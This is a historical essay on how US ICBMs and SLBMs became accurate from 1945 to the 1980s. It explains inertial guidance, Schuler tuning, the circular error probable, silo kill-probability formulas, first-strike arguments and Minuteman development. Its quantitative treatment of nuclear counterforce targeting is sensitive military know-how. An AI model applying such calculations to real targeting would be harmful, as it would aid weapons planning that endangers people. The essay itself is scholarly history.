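# How Nuclear Missiles Became Accurate, and Whether the Trend Could Have Been Stopped

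## What missile accuracy is and why it matters

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that carries a nuclear warhead thousands of kilometres, mostly in unpowered flight. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) does the same from under the sea. The United States put its first ICBM, Atlas, into service in 1959 and its first SLBM, Polaris, a year later. Those early missiles would typically have missed their targets by one to four kilometres. By 1990 the newest American missiles, MX on land and Trident II at sea, would have missed by about a hundred metres.

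A technological trajectory is a persistent pattern of technical change in one direction, such as the three-decade decline in missile errors. The term doesn't explain what sustains the pattern. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990, paperback 1993) that particular laboratories, armed services and military doctrines sustained this one, and that the laboratories and services could have acted differently. To many observers, the decline had seemed to need no explanation, because engineers improve things. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people and institutions want. On that view, better missiles were coming anyway, and laboratories and governments could at most speed them up or delay them a little.

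It is worth asking whether the trend could have been stopped, because not every nuclear strategy needed accurate missiles. A country that wants only to threaten an enemy's cities can do so with missiles that miss by a kilometre. Knowing how a missile finds its target helps explain why, and who would want one that misses by only a hundred metres.

### How inertial guidance works

A long-range missile flies for about half an hour, but its main engines burn only for the first three to five minutes. A smaller rocket then makes the last adjustments over a few more minutes and releases the warheads (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983, *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*). The warheads fall freely through space and hit the atmosphere at about seven kilometres a second. Because nothing steers them after release, the guidance system must release each one at the right point with the right velocity.

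Inertial guidance does this by measuring the missile's accelerations, without any outside signal that an enemy could jam. The system is built around a small platform on pivoting frames, which let the missile turn around it. Gyroscopes on the platform detect any rotation and motors cancel it, so the platform keeps the same orientation in space while the missile pitches over and shakes. Three accelerometers on the platform, set at right angles to one another, measure acceleration in each dimension.

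Accelerometers cannot sense gravity. Inside a falling lift an accelerometer reads zero, even though the lift is speeding towards the ground. So the missile's computer holds a mathematical model of the earth's gravity field, and adds to each measurement the pull of gravity at the place where it calculates the missile to be. It then integrates, which means adding up small changes over time. Writing *f* for the measured acceleration and *g* for gravity:

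velocity = starting velocity + ∫ (*f* + *g*) dt

position = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

The guidance computer continually compares its estimate of the missile's velocity with the velocity needed to carry a warhead from the missile's current position to the target. It steers the missile to reduce the difference and shuts off the engine when the two velocities match.

At intercontinental range, a velocity error of one metre per second at engine cut-off moves the point of impact by several kilometres. To land within a hundred metres of its target, a missile travelling at about seven kilometres per second can be off by only a few centimetres per second.

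A missile can miss even if its instruments are flawless. The computer needs a starting point, and a submarine's position and speed are never known exactly, whereas surveyors need to fix a silo's position only once. The target's position must also be known, which was difficult when the target was in the middle of the Soviet Union. The model of the Earth's gravity is never exact either. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, adds that errors can arise when the engine shuts down and the warhead separates, and that missiles of the time could not correct them. During re-entry, winds and variations in air density push the warhead off course, and its nose cone burns away unevenly, which makes it swerve. Heavy rain or snow wears the nose away faster.

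Bunn and Tsipis give rough sizes for these errors in the early 1980s. Guidance and re-entry could each contribute 100 metres or more, and gravity, the fuse and the location of the target could each add several tens of metres. When errors have independent causes, their total is the square root of the sum of their squares, so large errors contribute disproportionately. A missile with 100 metres of error from guidance, 100 from re-entry and 30 from each of three lesser causes has a total error of about 150 metres. Eliminating one of the 30-metre errors would reduce the total by three metres, while perfect guidance would reduce it by nearly forty.

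American engineers eventually reached the point where a better gyroscope would not have made a missile measurably more accurate. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Advanced Inertial Reference Sphere* (1997), the guidance unit of the MX drifted by less than 0.000015 degrees an hour and accounted for only about 1 per cent of the missile's inaccuracy. Researchers are still studying how much each cause contributes. Arthur and Kemp (2025), in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, simulated whole trajectories many times with randomly varied conditions to separate the effects of gravity, atmosphere and instruments at intercontinental range.

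### Measuring the miss

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle, centred on the aim point, within which half the warheads should land. Most of the others land not far outside it. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, about 6 per cent of warheads miss by more than twice the CEP and about one in five hundred by more than three times.

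This definition assumes that the warheads scatter around the aim point, but they may scatter around some other spot. Suppose a map places a whole field of silos 20 metres south of where it really is. Every warhead sent there will tend to land 20 metres south of its silo, however tight the grouping. This constant offset between the target and the average point of impact is called bias. When there is a bias, the CEP that specialists quote strictly describes only the scatter around that average point, so a missile can have an excellent CEP and still consistently land off target.

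Bias also makes the result of a large attack harder to predict. In an attack with 2,000 warheads, random errors vary independently from one warhead to the next, so good and bad luck even out, but an error that all the warheads share does not. Bunn and Tsipis compare the shared error to a single roll of two dice, where a two or a twelve should surprise no one.

The table below gives estimates for the main American missiles. The Atlas figures come from an engineering study, *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* (1960), which compared all-inertial guidance for the missile with radio-inertial guidance, in which ground stations tracked the missile and radioed instructions to it. Most of the land-based figures come from *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a declassified report for the Air Force. The figures for submarine missiles up to Poseidon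 come from the U.S. Navy's own short history of the programme, published in 2021. The Trident II figures come from a table by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2013), a non-profit that works on nuclear security.

| Missile and year of entry into service | Estimated CEP in metres | Source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas (1959) | 800 radio-inertial; 2,300 all-inertial | *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* | Calculated, for a range of about 10,200 km; omits some 900 m of error from re-entry, gravity and engine cut-off |
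| Polaris A-1 (1960) | 3,700 | U.S. Navy | Round figure, "two nautical miles" |
| Minuteman I (1962) | 1,500 | Builder and colleagues | Round figure, 5,000 feet |
| Titan II (1963) | 1,300 | Builder and colleagues | Single estimate, no range given |
| Polaris A-3 (1964) | 800 to 930 | U.S. Navy | "Half a mile", which may be statute or nautical |
| Minuteman II (1965) | 850 at first; 670 by 1975 | Builder and colleagues | Same missile, improved in service |
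| Minuteman III (1970) | 300 or 430 in 1975; 185 by 1983 | Builder and colleagues; Bunn and Tsipis | The 1975 report contains both of the earlier figures |
| Poseidon (1971) | 400 to 460 | U.S. Navy | "A quarter mile", again ambiguous |
| MX (1986) | about 100 | Public reference works | Round estimate, not an official measurement |
| Trident II (1990) | 90 | NTI | Unofficial; the table has 91 m, apparently 300 feet converted |

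Accuracy clearly improved, but the individual numbers are less reliable than they look. The Atlas figures cover only guidance errors. Combining them with the omitted 900 metres as described above raises them to about 1.2 and 2.5 kilometres. The two values for Minuteman III in 1975 differ by 40 per cent, yet both appear as current figures in one secret report for the service that owned the missile. CEPs also have to be estimated, because the missiles have never flown to their real targets. Still, no plausible correction would eliminate an improvement of a factor of ten or more.

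### Cities and silos

Countercity targeting means aiming nuclear weapons at cities, while counterforce targeting means aiming them at the opponent's military forces, especially its missile silos. Strategists also use the term "countervalue," which covers industry as well as cities. A warhead has to land far closer to its target to destroy a silo than to destroy a city.

Bunn and Tsipis describe the explosion of a 550-kiloton warhead, equal to 550,000 tons of TNT. After ten seconds the shock wave has travelled about five kilometres and still exerts some 5 pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure, enough to wreck most houses. American Minuteman silos, which were underground concrete tubes with massive doors, could withstand roughly 2,000 psi, and the same warhead produces that pressure only within about 300 metres. A warhead that missed by one kilometre would therefore fail to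 destroy a silo, whereas the same miss against a city would only change which districts suffered most.

American war plans had given priority to attacking Soviet forces since the early 1950s, as Leitenberg shows from declassified records. But military targets such as airfields, naval bases and radars stand in the open and are nearly as easy to destroy as houses. Accuracy became decisive because of silos, which both superpowers began to build in the 1960s.

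A standard formula expresses the relation. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, derives it from two simplifications: a warhead destroys everything within a certain lethal radius and nothing beyond it, and the shots scatter evenly around the target with no bias. Then

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the result is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. If the lethal radius for a silo is 250 metres, a missile with a CEP of 500 metres has a ratio of one half. Squaring that gives an exponent of a quarter, so the chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5^0.25, or about 16 per cent. With a CEP of 250 metres the chance is 50 per cent, and with a CEP of 125 metres the exponent is 4 and the chance is about 94 per cent. Halving the error twice therefore turns a missile that would probably fail into one that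 would probably succeed. These figures assume that the missile does not break down on the way. The same formula gives 37 and 21 per cent for the two 1975 Minuteman III figures, so the disagreement between them matters.

Increasing a warhead's yield also helps, but is much less effective than improving its accuracy. Lethal radius grows only with the cube root of explosive yield, because the blast spreads through a volume. Halving the CEP doubles the ratio of lethal radius to CEP. Doubling that ratio by enlarging the lethal radius requires a warhead 2³, or eight, times as powerful. Strategists often combined yield and CEP in an index of lethality, *K*, which is the yield to the power of two-thirds divided by the square of the CEP. Doubling the yield multiplies *K* by 1.6, while halving the CEP multiplies it by 4. (Leitenberg mistakenly has halving the CEP multiply *K* by eight, which is the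 equivalent increase in yield. His own formula gives four.) In Washburn's example, a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of a quarter of a nautical mile has a 49 per cent chance of destroying a target that can withstand 1,000 psi. If the CEP were a full nautical mile, an attacker would need sixteen such warheads to have the same chance.

Builder and colleagues calculated that one Titan II warhead in the American arsenal of 1975 had an 18 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet silo of the newest type. One Minuteman III warhead had the same chance, assuming the more favourable figure for its accuracy. The Titan's warhead was about fifty times as powerful, but the Minuteman's made up the difference by landing four times closer to the target.

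An 18 per cent chance was not much of a threat, and the defender could always reinforce its silos with more concrete. Leitenberg gives the later Minuteman III warhead, the Mark 12A, a 97 per cent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 300 psi, 59 per cent for 2,000 psi and 26 per cent for 10,000. Harder silos gave an attacker a reason to want still smaller errors, unless its targets were cities.

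### The fear of a first strike

By the mid-1960s, neither superpower could expect to disarm the other. Lieber and Press (2016) attribute this to the number and variety of weapons an attacker would have had to destroy, and to the limits of guidance systems at the time. Enough weapons would survive to make retaliation certain. Better guidance could remove the second obstacle, and MIRVs weakened the first by putting several warheads on one missile and sending each to its own target. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later.

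When every missile carried one warhead, an attack on silos would use up at least as many missiles as it destroyed, and probably more. A missile with ten accurate warheads can aim two warheads at each of five silos. If each silo holds a missile with ten warheads, one missile may eliminate fifty warheads, which gives the advantage to whoever fires first.

The argument then leads to what strategists call crisis instability. If both sides keep accurate missiles with multiple warheads in silos, each government knows in a grave crisis that its missiles are most useful before the other side fires and may be worthless afterwards. War could start even if neither side wants it, if each thinks the other might be about to strike and knows that the other is reasoning the same way. A government can avoid losing its missiles on the ground by resolving to launch them as soon as its radars and satellites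 indicate an attack, but then a false alarm could start the war, with less than half an hour to find the mistake.

American officials worried more about a version of the argument that Leitenberg attributes to Paul Nitze, a veteran government strategist. In this version, the Soviet Union destroys most American ICBMs with a fraction of its own. The president still has submarines, but their missiles are too inaccurate to destroy much except cities, and if he attacked Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would destroy American cities with the missiles it had held in reserve. He therefore does nothing, and since everyone can foresee this, the Soviet Union could use the threat of such an attack to extract concessions without ever firing.

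Critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin and the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy did not think the strike would work. They also thought it absurd for Soviet leaders to risk their country on the guess that an American president with thousands of warheads left would not use them. Evidence cannot settle whether a president would have retaliated, but Bunn and Tsipis tested the first objection by calculation.

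They took the Soviet SS-19, with 550-kiloton warheads and an estimated CEP of 250 metres. The formula gives one warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo and two warheads an 86 per cent chance, the sort of result that caused alarm in Washington. Allowing for one missile in four to malfunction reduces the second figure to 72 per cent. The strike would destroy 66 per cent of the silos if the CEP in war were 10 per cent worse than expected, and 68 per cent if the silos were 20 per cent harder than Soviet intelligence believed. One warhead's explosion could also damage the next, an effect called "fratricide". A second warhead arriving ten minutes after the first would have to pass through a cloud of dust and debris at six kilometres a second. If every such factor went against the attacker, the strike would destroy only 45 per cent of the Minuteman silos, even with no bias. ICBMs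 in any case made up only about a quarter of American strategic forces.

These numbers make a deliberate surprise attack in peacetime look close to insane, and the critics had the stronger argument on that point. The numbers do less to rule out crisis instability, in which a government compares striking first with being struck rather than with peace. They also don't remove the fear of attack. A prudent attacker assumes his weapons will do worse than expected, while a prudent defender assumes they will do better, so the same missile with the same CEP can look like a reckless gamble to the attacker and a mortal threat to the defender. Each improvement in accuracy could therefore alarm one side without giving the other any usable advantage.

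Building accurate missiles could also leave a country worse off. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration proposed to answer Soviet accuracy with the MX, a missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. It planned to put a hundred of them, each with ten warheads, into existing Minuteman silos. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if the Soviet Union gave its largest single-warhead missiles its best guidance, a strike on that force with 200 warheads would destroy 770 American warheads, even if the uncertainties went against the attacker.

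## Making inertial guidance believable, 1945 to 1960

Before anyone could make inertial guidance accurate, its funders had to believe that it could work over long distances at all. The Germans had used gyroscopes and accelerometers on the V-2 rocket, but it flew only about 300 kilometres. Mueller, in *A History of Inertial Guidance*, puts the CEP of its standard guidance system at 5 kilometres over a range of 200 kilometres. After the war the U.S. Air Force wanted bombers and cruise missiles that could navigate on their own for hours, and some eminent physicists thought this impossible in principle.

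### The problem of the vertical

A passenger in a sealed box cannot tell whether the force pressing on him comes from gravity or from the box speeding up. Einstein built his general theory of relativity on this equivalence. Inertial navigation in an aircraft seems to require telling the two apart. The aircraft's accelerometers sit on a platform that should be level. If the platform tilts slightly, they register part of the upward push that holds the aircraft against gravity, and the system wrongly counts it as forward acceleration.

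A plumb line in an aircraft points straight down only while the aircraft flies steadily. If the aircraft accelerates at a hundredth of the acceleration due to gravity, the line tilts back by about 0.6 degrees. One degree corresponds to 111 kilometres on the earth's surface, so a system that treated the line as vertical could misjudge its position by more than 60 kilometres.

The physicist George Gamow sat on the guidance panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. MacKenzie reports that Gamow accused the military of wasting money on something that could not be done. Zimmerman (1992), reviewing MacKenzie's book in *Physics Today*, gives the title of Gamow's paper as "Vertical, Vertical, Who's Got the Vertical?" and adds that the British physicist Patrick Blackett raised similar objections.

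An answer to this objection had existed since 1923, when the German engineer Max Schuler described a pendulum as long as the earth's radius. Its bob would sit at the centre of the earth and stay there however abruptly the top moved, so the pendulum would always point straight down. Its period would be 84.4 minutes, or 2π√(R/g), where R is the earth's radius and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Nobody can build such a pendulum, but engineers can make a platform behave like one. Walter Wrigley, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the theory in a 1941 dissertation, according to *How Doc Draper Became the Father of Inertial Guidance* (Hattis, 2019).

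Bollay (1966), in *A Critical Meeting on the Development of Inertial Navigation*, explains the method. The system integrates acceleration twice to find the distance travelled, divides by the earth's radius, and turns the platform through the resulting angle. That keeps the platform level as the aircraft follows the curve of the earth. Now suppose an accelerometer reads too high by an amount *a*. The system overestimates its distance by *x* and turns the platform too far, by *x*/R. The excess tilt makes the accelerometer register a false acceleration in the opposite direction, which counteracts the original error:

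d²*x*/dt² = *a* − (*g*/R)*x*

*x* = (*a*R/*g*)(1 − cos ωt), where ω = √(*g*/R)

The error therefore swings back and forth every 84.4 minutes instead of growing with the square of the time. In one of Bollay's examples, the platform starts tilted by a hundredth of a degree. The correction limits the error in the aircraft's position to about 2.2 kilometres, whereas without it the error would reach nearly 90 kilometres after two hours and fifty minutes. *Schuler Pendulum and Inertial Navigation* points out that such errors would grow indefinitely without gravity, the supposed obstacle.

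A steadily drifting gyroscope still causes an error that grows, but roughly in proportion to time rather than to the cube of time. With a drift of 0.01 degrees an hour, the error after a ten-hour flight is 11 kilometres instead of about 3,700.

None of this mattered much to a ballistic missile, because its engines burn for only minutes and its crew can level the platform before launch, when a plumb line is reliable. But in the late 1940s the Air Force was mainly paying for aircraft and cruise missiles, and the laboratories that later designed guidance for its ballistic missiles depended on that money. If Gamow had won the argument, they might have had little to offer when the ICBM programme began.

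### The floated gyroscope

Schuler's pendulum resolved the objection in principle, but nobody yet had good enough instruments. Charles Stark Draper, who had supervised Wrigley, ran MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory. In 1947, according to MacKenzie, Draper estimated that gyroscopes would have to improve a hundredfold to keep an aircraft's error to one mile after an hour's flight, and a thousandfold for a ten-hour flight.

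If Draper meant nautical miles, each a sixtieth of a degree on the earth's surface, existing gyroscopes drifted by nearly two degrees an hour, and he wanted to reduce that to a six-hundredth of a degree. He does not seem to have exaggerated the difficulty, since Bollay put the drift of the best wartime aircraft gyroscopes at about 12 degrees an hour and that of the V-2's gyroscopes at roughly a tenth as much.

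Gyroscopes drift because of stray forces. When a force pushes on the axle of a spinning wheel, the axle swings at right angles to the push, an effect called precession. A little friction in a bearing or a slight imbalance is enough to cause it. Draper's laboratory reduced the friction by floating the wheel.

Duffy (1994) describes the design in *Charles Stark Draper*. The wheel spins inside a sealed cylinder, which sits inside a slightly larger can. A dense fluid fills the gap between them, which is only a few thousandths of an inch wide. The fluid supports the cylinder's weight, so the pivots at its ends bear almost no load. The cylinder can rotate only around its long axis, so engineers call this a single-degree-of-freedom gyroscope. A platform needs three, one for each dimension.

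Each gyroscope senses rotation about an axis at right angles to both the cylinder's length and the wheel's axle. When the platform turns about that axis, precession twists the cylinder inside the can. The twisting force is proportional to the wheel's angular momentum, *H*, and to the speed of the turn. The fluid resists in proportion to the speed at which the cylinder rotates, with a drag constant *C*. The two balance:

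*H* × (platform's rate of turn) = *C* × (cylinder's rate of turn)

Integrating both sides over time shows that the cylinder's angle is *H*/*C* times the angle through which the platform has turned, and the fluid performs this integration. An electrical sensor detects the cylinder's movement, and a motor turns the platform back until the sensor's signal returns to zero.

The fluid's density and viscosity changed with temperature, so the laboratory had to control the temperature closely. Sealants reacted with the fluid and gave off gas bubbles. Even the hair-thin wires that powered the wheel's motor could twist the cylinder. Draper's team gradually replaced steel and aluminium parts with beryllium, which is light and holds its shape but is hazardous to machine. The team later used magnets to keep the cylinder centred. Draper may not have been the first to invent the instrument. Duffy mentions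 that Ben Johnson of General Electric filed a patent slightly earlier, but the company did not pursue it.

The laboratory derived its accelerometers from the same design. In an accelerometer, the floating part is deliberately unbalanced so that acceleration twists it. A motor rotates the whole instrument just fast enough for precession to cancel the twist. The speed of rotation is proportional to the acceleration, so the total angle turned gives the velocity gained. Mueller had built an unfloated version for the V-2, and Draper's laboratory built a floated one after acquiring Mueller's instrument from an unexploded rocket.

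Duffy notes that accelerometers are more critical than gyroscopes in a ballistic missile, because the gyroscopes have so little time to drift. A gyroscope that met Draper's ten-hour goal would drift by little more than a ten-thousandth of a degree during a five-minute burn. At seven kilometres a second, that drift would cause a velocity error of less than two centimetres a second, about the accuracy a missile needs to land within a hundred metres. The comparison is generous, because a rocket shakes its instruments far harder than a bomber does. But the bomber work of 1947 was aiming at roughly the gyroscope performance that hundred-metre missiles would need.

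### Persuading the sponsors

In 1947 nobody could prove that a thousandfold improvement was possible, and sponsors would have to pay for years before they found out. Draper was well placed to ask for the money because his laboratory had designed the Mark 14, a gyroscopic sight for ships' anti-aircraft guns, during the war. The U.S. Navy ignored the sight at first and the British bought it, but industry eventually built about 100,000. By 1949 the columnist Joseph Alsop was suggesting in the *New York Herald Tribune* that Draper's gyroscope might be one of the great unnoticed events of the age. Hack the Moon (2019), a website on the laboratory's history, reproduces the passage.

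Draper also taught many of the officers who later judged his proposals. One of them, Leighton Davis, went on to the Air Force's armament laboratory at Wright Field. Talks between the two men in 1944 led to a 1945 contract for a self-contained bombing system meant to miss by no more than two miles after ten hours in the air.

Draper responded to Gamow's attack by organising a classified conference and inviting Gamow, along with the groups the Air Force was already paying to work on inertial navigation. Gamow did not attend. According to MacKenzie, his absence was taken as an admission that he was wrong, and the funding continued. The participants were hardly neutral, since most had contracts that depended on the outcome.

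Flight tests made inertial guidance harder to dismiss. In 1949 the laboratory tested FEBE, a 1.8-tonne system that still checked its position against the sun and stars. Its successor, the 1.4-tonne SPIRE, used no outside reference in flight. In February 1953 SPIRE steered a B-29 bomber on autopilot from Massachusetts to Los Angeles. The next day the team presented the results at a symposium called to discuss whether such a flight was possible. Hattis, an engineer at the laboratory, writes that SPIRE performed to specification, but he gives no figure for its error on arrival.

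Other methods of persuasion were less rigorous. MacKenzie describes how Draper gave sponsors unscaled graphs of instrument performance, so they could see the shape of a curve but not how large the errors were.

The laboratory then had to build its instruments repeatedly. It trained the workers who assembled them, and even the janitors, because a speck of dust could spoil a gyroscope with such a narrow gap. Draper spent hours with the craftsmen who put together the bearings, according to Duffy, and supported his suppliers until industrial orders could keep them going.

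MacKenzie calls this mixture of activities "heterogeneous engineering", a term he takes from the sociologist John Law for arranging people and institutions as well as machine parts. In this sense, building an accurate gyroscope included winning the trust of an Air Force colonel, whose support was needed to fund improvements, and having a janitor keep the laboratory free of dust that would have made the gyroscope drift.

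Draper had rivals. Northrop was developing star-tracking guidance for a cruise missile. Mueller and other engineers from the V-2 programme worked for the U.S. Army at Huntsville, Alabama, where they supported their instruments on a film of gas instead of liquid. A group at North American Aviation became Autonetics, which later won the guidance contract for the Minuteman missile over Draper.

In 1949 Bollay, North American's technical director for missiles, briefed Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force. Symington had just heard from a distinguished scientist, whom Bollay calls only "Dr. X", that a missile with a range of 2,000 miles might miss by 150 miles. Bollay claimed errors less than a hundredth as large, and Symington asked Bollay's team to repeat the briefing with Dr. X in the room. Dr. X objected that instrument errors grow with the square or cube of flight time. North American's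 guidance chief, a former student of Dr. X, went through the derivation of the 84-minute period, and Dr. X admitted that he would not have thought such precision possible. Bollay reconstructed the conversation seventeen years later, but Symington confirmed in a letter that the second briefing had changed the scientist's thinking.

This episode makes it hard to believe that Draper created inertial guidance by persuasion alone. Several American groups were working on it, and Duffy says that Soviet engineers reached the same concepts at about the same time. Dr. X also conceded to a physics argument that any competent critic could check. Heterogeneous engineering does more to explain what happened next, when sponsors kept paying for a level of performance that no derivation could guarantee.

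### Radio against inertial guidance

Even after SPIRE's flight, the Air Force chose to guide its first ICBMs by radio from ground stations, a method engineers understood better. Draper complained that "electronischers" had shut him out, meaning the electronics specialists at Ramo-Wooldridge, the company advising General Bernard Schriever's missile programme. But the Air Force also had a practical reason to wait. It planned to make the final version of Atlas fully inertial and knew this would take a massive research effort, according to a programme history in Air Force/Space Digest (1964).

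Radio was probably the more accurate system, too. *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* compares the two at four ranges, including the one quoted earlier:

| Range (km) | Radio-inertial CEP (km) | All-inertial CEP (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,800 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,200 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 12,800 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 16,100 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

In the 1960 report, inertial guidance was more accurate than radio only at the longest range, well beyond what Atlas needed. The calculations rest on instrument errors quoted by the two manufacturers. Some later reference works suggest that the inertial system was more accurate. The National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM* gives the radio system an accuracy of a mile and a half, while *Convair B-65/SM-65/CGM-16/HGM-16 Atlas* gives the inertial version a CEP of about 600 metres. Neither source explains how its figure was derived, and the 1960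 report has the advantage of testing both systems on the same simulated missile. MacKenzie also found that people at the time thought radio was more accurate. Radio had already improved the accuracy of the V-2, when a radio beam cut the rocket's sideways error to about 800 metres.

Yet inertial guidance replaced radio guidance, largely because radio-guided missiles depended on ground stations. An enemy might jam the signals or bomb the station, and in the first Atlas units a single station served three missiles. Inertial missiles needed no station after launch, so the Air Force could scatter them. Air Force/Space Digest gives this as an advantage of the inertial Titan II over the radio-guided Titan I, because dispersed missiles were more likely to survive a surprise attack.

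The Air Force could give up some accuracy because its requirement was so loose that either guidance system could easily meet it. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann set the requirements for Atlas in the mid-1950s. Hydrogen bombs had become light enough for a missile to carry, and with a one-megaton warhead the committee accepted a CEP of five miles, according to Wildenberg in *Hot Spot of Invention*.

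Draper's former students helped the case for inertial guidance. Schriever's guidance expert, Lieutenant Colonel Paul Blasingame, had earned his doctorate in Draper's department at MIT. MacKenzie calls this network the "guidance mafia". Its members argued that accuracy was not the most important quality in a missile. They had a good case because the radio stations were vulnerable, and the Air Force might well have reached the same decision without the network.

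The change from radio to inertial guidance came in stages. Thor, a shorter-range missile whose guidance grew out of the MIT laboratory's work for Atlas, first flew under full inertial control in December 1957. Later Atlas models followed, then Titan II and Minuteman. At first the change reduced accuracy. Minuteman I entered service in 1962 with an estimated CEP of 1,500 metres, compared with about 1,200 metres for the radio-guided Atlas of three years earlier, including errors from outside the Atlas guidance system.

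## The Air Force pursues accuracy while aviation settles for less, 1960 to 1986

Minuteman I was less accurate than the radio-guided Atlas but far easier to keep ready. Its solid fuel needed no pumping and its guidance system ran day and night, so a crew could launch it in under a minute. The Air Force eventually put a thousand Minutemen in silos. Between 1962 and 1986, the Air Force reduced the CEP of its newest ICBM from about 1,500 metres to about 100.

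### From Minuteman I to Minuteman III

Draper used liquid to reduce friction in his gyroscopes, while Autonetics, which built the guidance for Minuteman, used gas. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (Shirriff, 2024) describes a rotor that spins around a fixed ball the size of a marble, separated from it by a very thin layer of hydrogen. The two surfaces rub only when the rotor starts or stops, which rarely happens because the system is kept running. Each gyroscope senses tilt in two directions, so two of them can replace three of Draper's.

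Much of the difficulty in aiming a Minuteman I came before launch. The crew had to rotate the whole missile in its silo until it faced the target. Surveyors measured the angles between the North Star and three concrete monuments outside, then transferred the direction into the silo through a sighting tube. An autocollimator in the silo shone a beam through a window in the missile onto a mirror on the guidance platform. If the beam did not return exactly parallel, the platform turned until it did.

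This had to be done very precisely. If the missile starts out in a direction that is wrong by a small angle θ (in radians), it lands to one side of the target by roughly

sideways miss = R sin(*d*/R) × θ

where R is the earth's radius and *d* is the range. At 10,000 kilometres, an error of a thousandth of a degree moves the impact by about 110 metres.

For Minuteman II, which entered service in 1965, Autonetics redesigned the platform so that a mirror on it turned instead of the missile. The new platform also carried a gyrocompass, which finds north by sensing the earth's rotation. At first the gyrocompass only checked the optical alignment, but it later became the main method of alignment. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the new guidance system could store the coordinates of eight targets. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that Minuteman II used the pendulous integrating gyro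 accelerometer, the type that Mueller had invented for the V-2.

The computer changed as well. Minuteman I's computer worked on one bit at a time, had no instruction for division, and kept its entire program and data on a small magnetic disk that held 2,727 words of 24 bits each. Minuteman II's was one of the first computers built from integrated circuits. It was hardly faster, but it was much smaller and held 7,222 words. The new circuits caused serious reliability problems at first. Minuteman III's computer held 14,137 words, but its programmers were still so short of space that they dropped features to save 47 words.

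Memory mattered for accuracy because a computer can subtract any error that it can predict. Suppose an accelerometer adds a constant error *b* to every reading and multiplies the true acceleration by *k*, which should be exactly 1. Held upright and at rest, it reads *b* + *kg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Upside down, it reads *b* − *kg*. The two readings are enough to find both errors:

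*b* = (upright reading + inverted reading) / 2

*k* = (upright reading − inverted reading) / 2*g*

Minuteman's platform had four level detectors so that it could be set at several known angles to gravity for this kind of calibration. If *k* were wrong by one part in 100,000 and nobody corrected it, the measured speed of a missile travelling at seven kilometres a second would be off by seven centimetres a second, and the missile would miss by a few hundred metres. The equations for a real instrument contain many more such terms, including errors that grow with the square of the acceleration. Engineers call the full set an error model, and each term takes up computer memory. In the late 1970s the Air Force improved Minuteman III largely by rewriting its software to include a better mathematical description of how the platform and accelerometers behaved in flight.

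| Missile | Computer memory (words) | Main changes in guidance | Estimated CEP in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman I (1962) | 2,727 | Gas-bearing gyroscopes | 1,500 |
| Minuteman II (1965) | 7,222 | New platform, gyrocompass and accelerometers | 850, later 670 |
| Minuteman III (1970) | 14,137 | Extra stage to aim the warheads; later a better error model | 300 or 430, later 185 |

The memory figures are Shirriff's, and the CEPs are those given earlier. They do not measure how much each change contributed, and some of the improvement had nothing to do with guidance. The first American re-entry vehicles were blunt and had a thick metal shield that absorbed heat. Later ones had a coating that carried heat away as it burned off. David Stumpf writes in an article republished by the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025) that this change made the vehicles lighter and more accurate. A slimmer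 vehicle loses less speed in the atmosphere, so the wind has less time to push it off course.

### Finding the largest error

These changes follow a pattern that the historian Thomas Hughes described with a military term, the reverse salient. When an army advances unevenly, a reverse salient is a stretch of the front that has fallen behind. In a technical system, it is the part that holds back the rest, so it attracts inventive effort. Engineers restate the lag as what Hughes called a critical problem, one specific enough to solve. Once they solve it, another part holds the system back, and they move on to that. MacKenzie found this cycle in missile guidance.

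Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so engineers gain most by reducing the largest. If a missile has four sources of error, of 800, 300, 200 and 100 metres, the total is about 880 metres. Halving the largest reduces the total to about 550 metres, and halving it again reduces the total to about 420. The 300-metre error is then the largest, and reducing it improves accuracy much more than it would have at the start.

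Friction in gyroscopes had been the largest problem in the late 1940s, but accelerometers and alignment mattered more for the first Minutemen. Minuteman III then put new demands on the gyroscopes. Its three main stages burned for 180 seconds, but the small fourth stage that aimed the warheads could operate for another 440, so the gyroscopes had to hold their orientation for more than ten minutes. The fourth stage also improved accuracy, because its low thrust allowed much finer adjustments to velocity than shutting down a large rocket at the right moment. Spaceline's *Minuteman III Fact Sheet* lists the thrust of its main motor as only 300 pounds.

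Which part of a missile lags depends on the missile's goal. The next step in a cycle like this can seem to follow from the technology alone, because any competent engineer reading the same list of errors would pick the same one. But for an attack on cities, Minuteman I's CEP of 1,500 metres was already good enough, and the part most in need of work might have been the unreliable microcircuits. It made sense to treat accuracy as lagging only if the missile had to destroy something small and hard.

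### Counterforce and multiple warheads

Air Force officers had planned to attack military targets since the days when they had only bombers, but Polaris gave them a new reason to insist on it. If missiles existed to threaten Soviet cities, a submarine was a better place for them than a silo, because the enemy could not find it. But Polaris missed by nearly four kilometres, so it could not threaten a silo. Accuracy gave the Air Force a mission that the Navy could not yet take over. Conviction and self-interest both favoured accuracy, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

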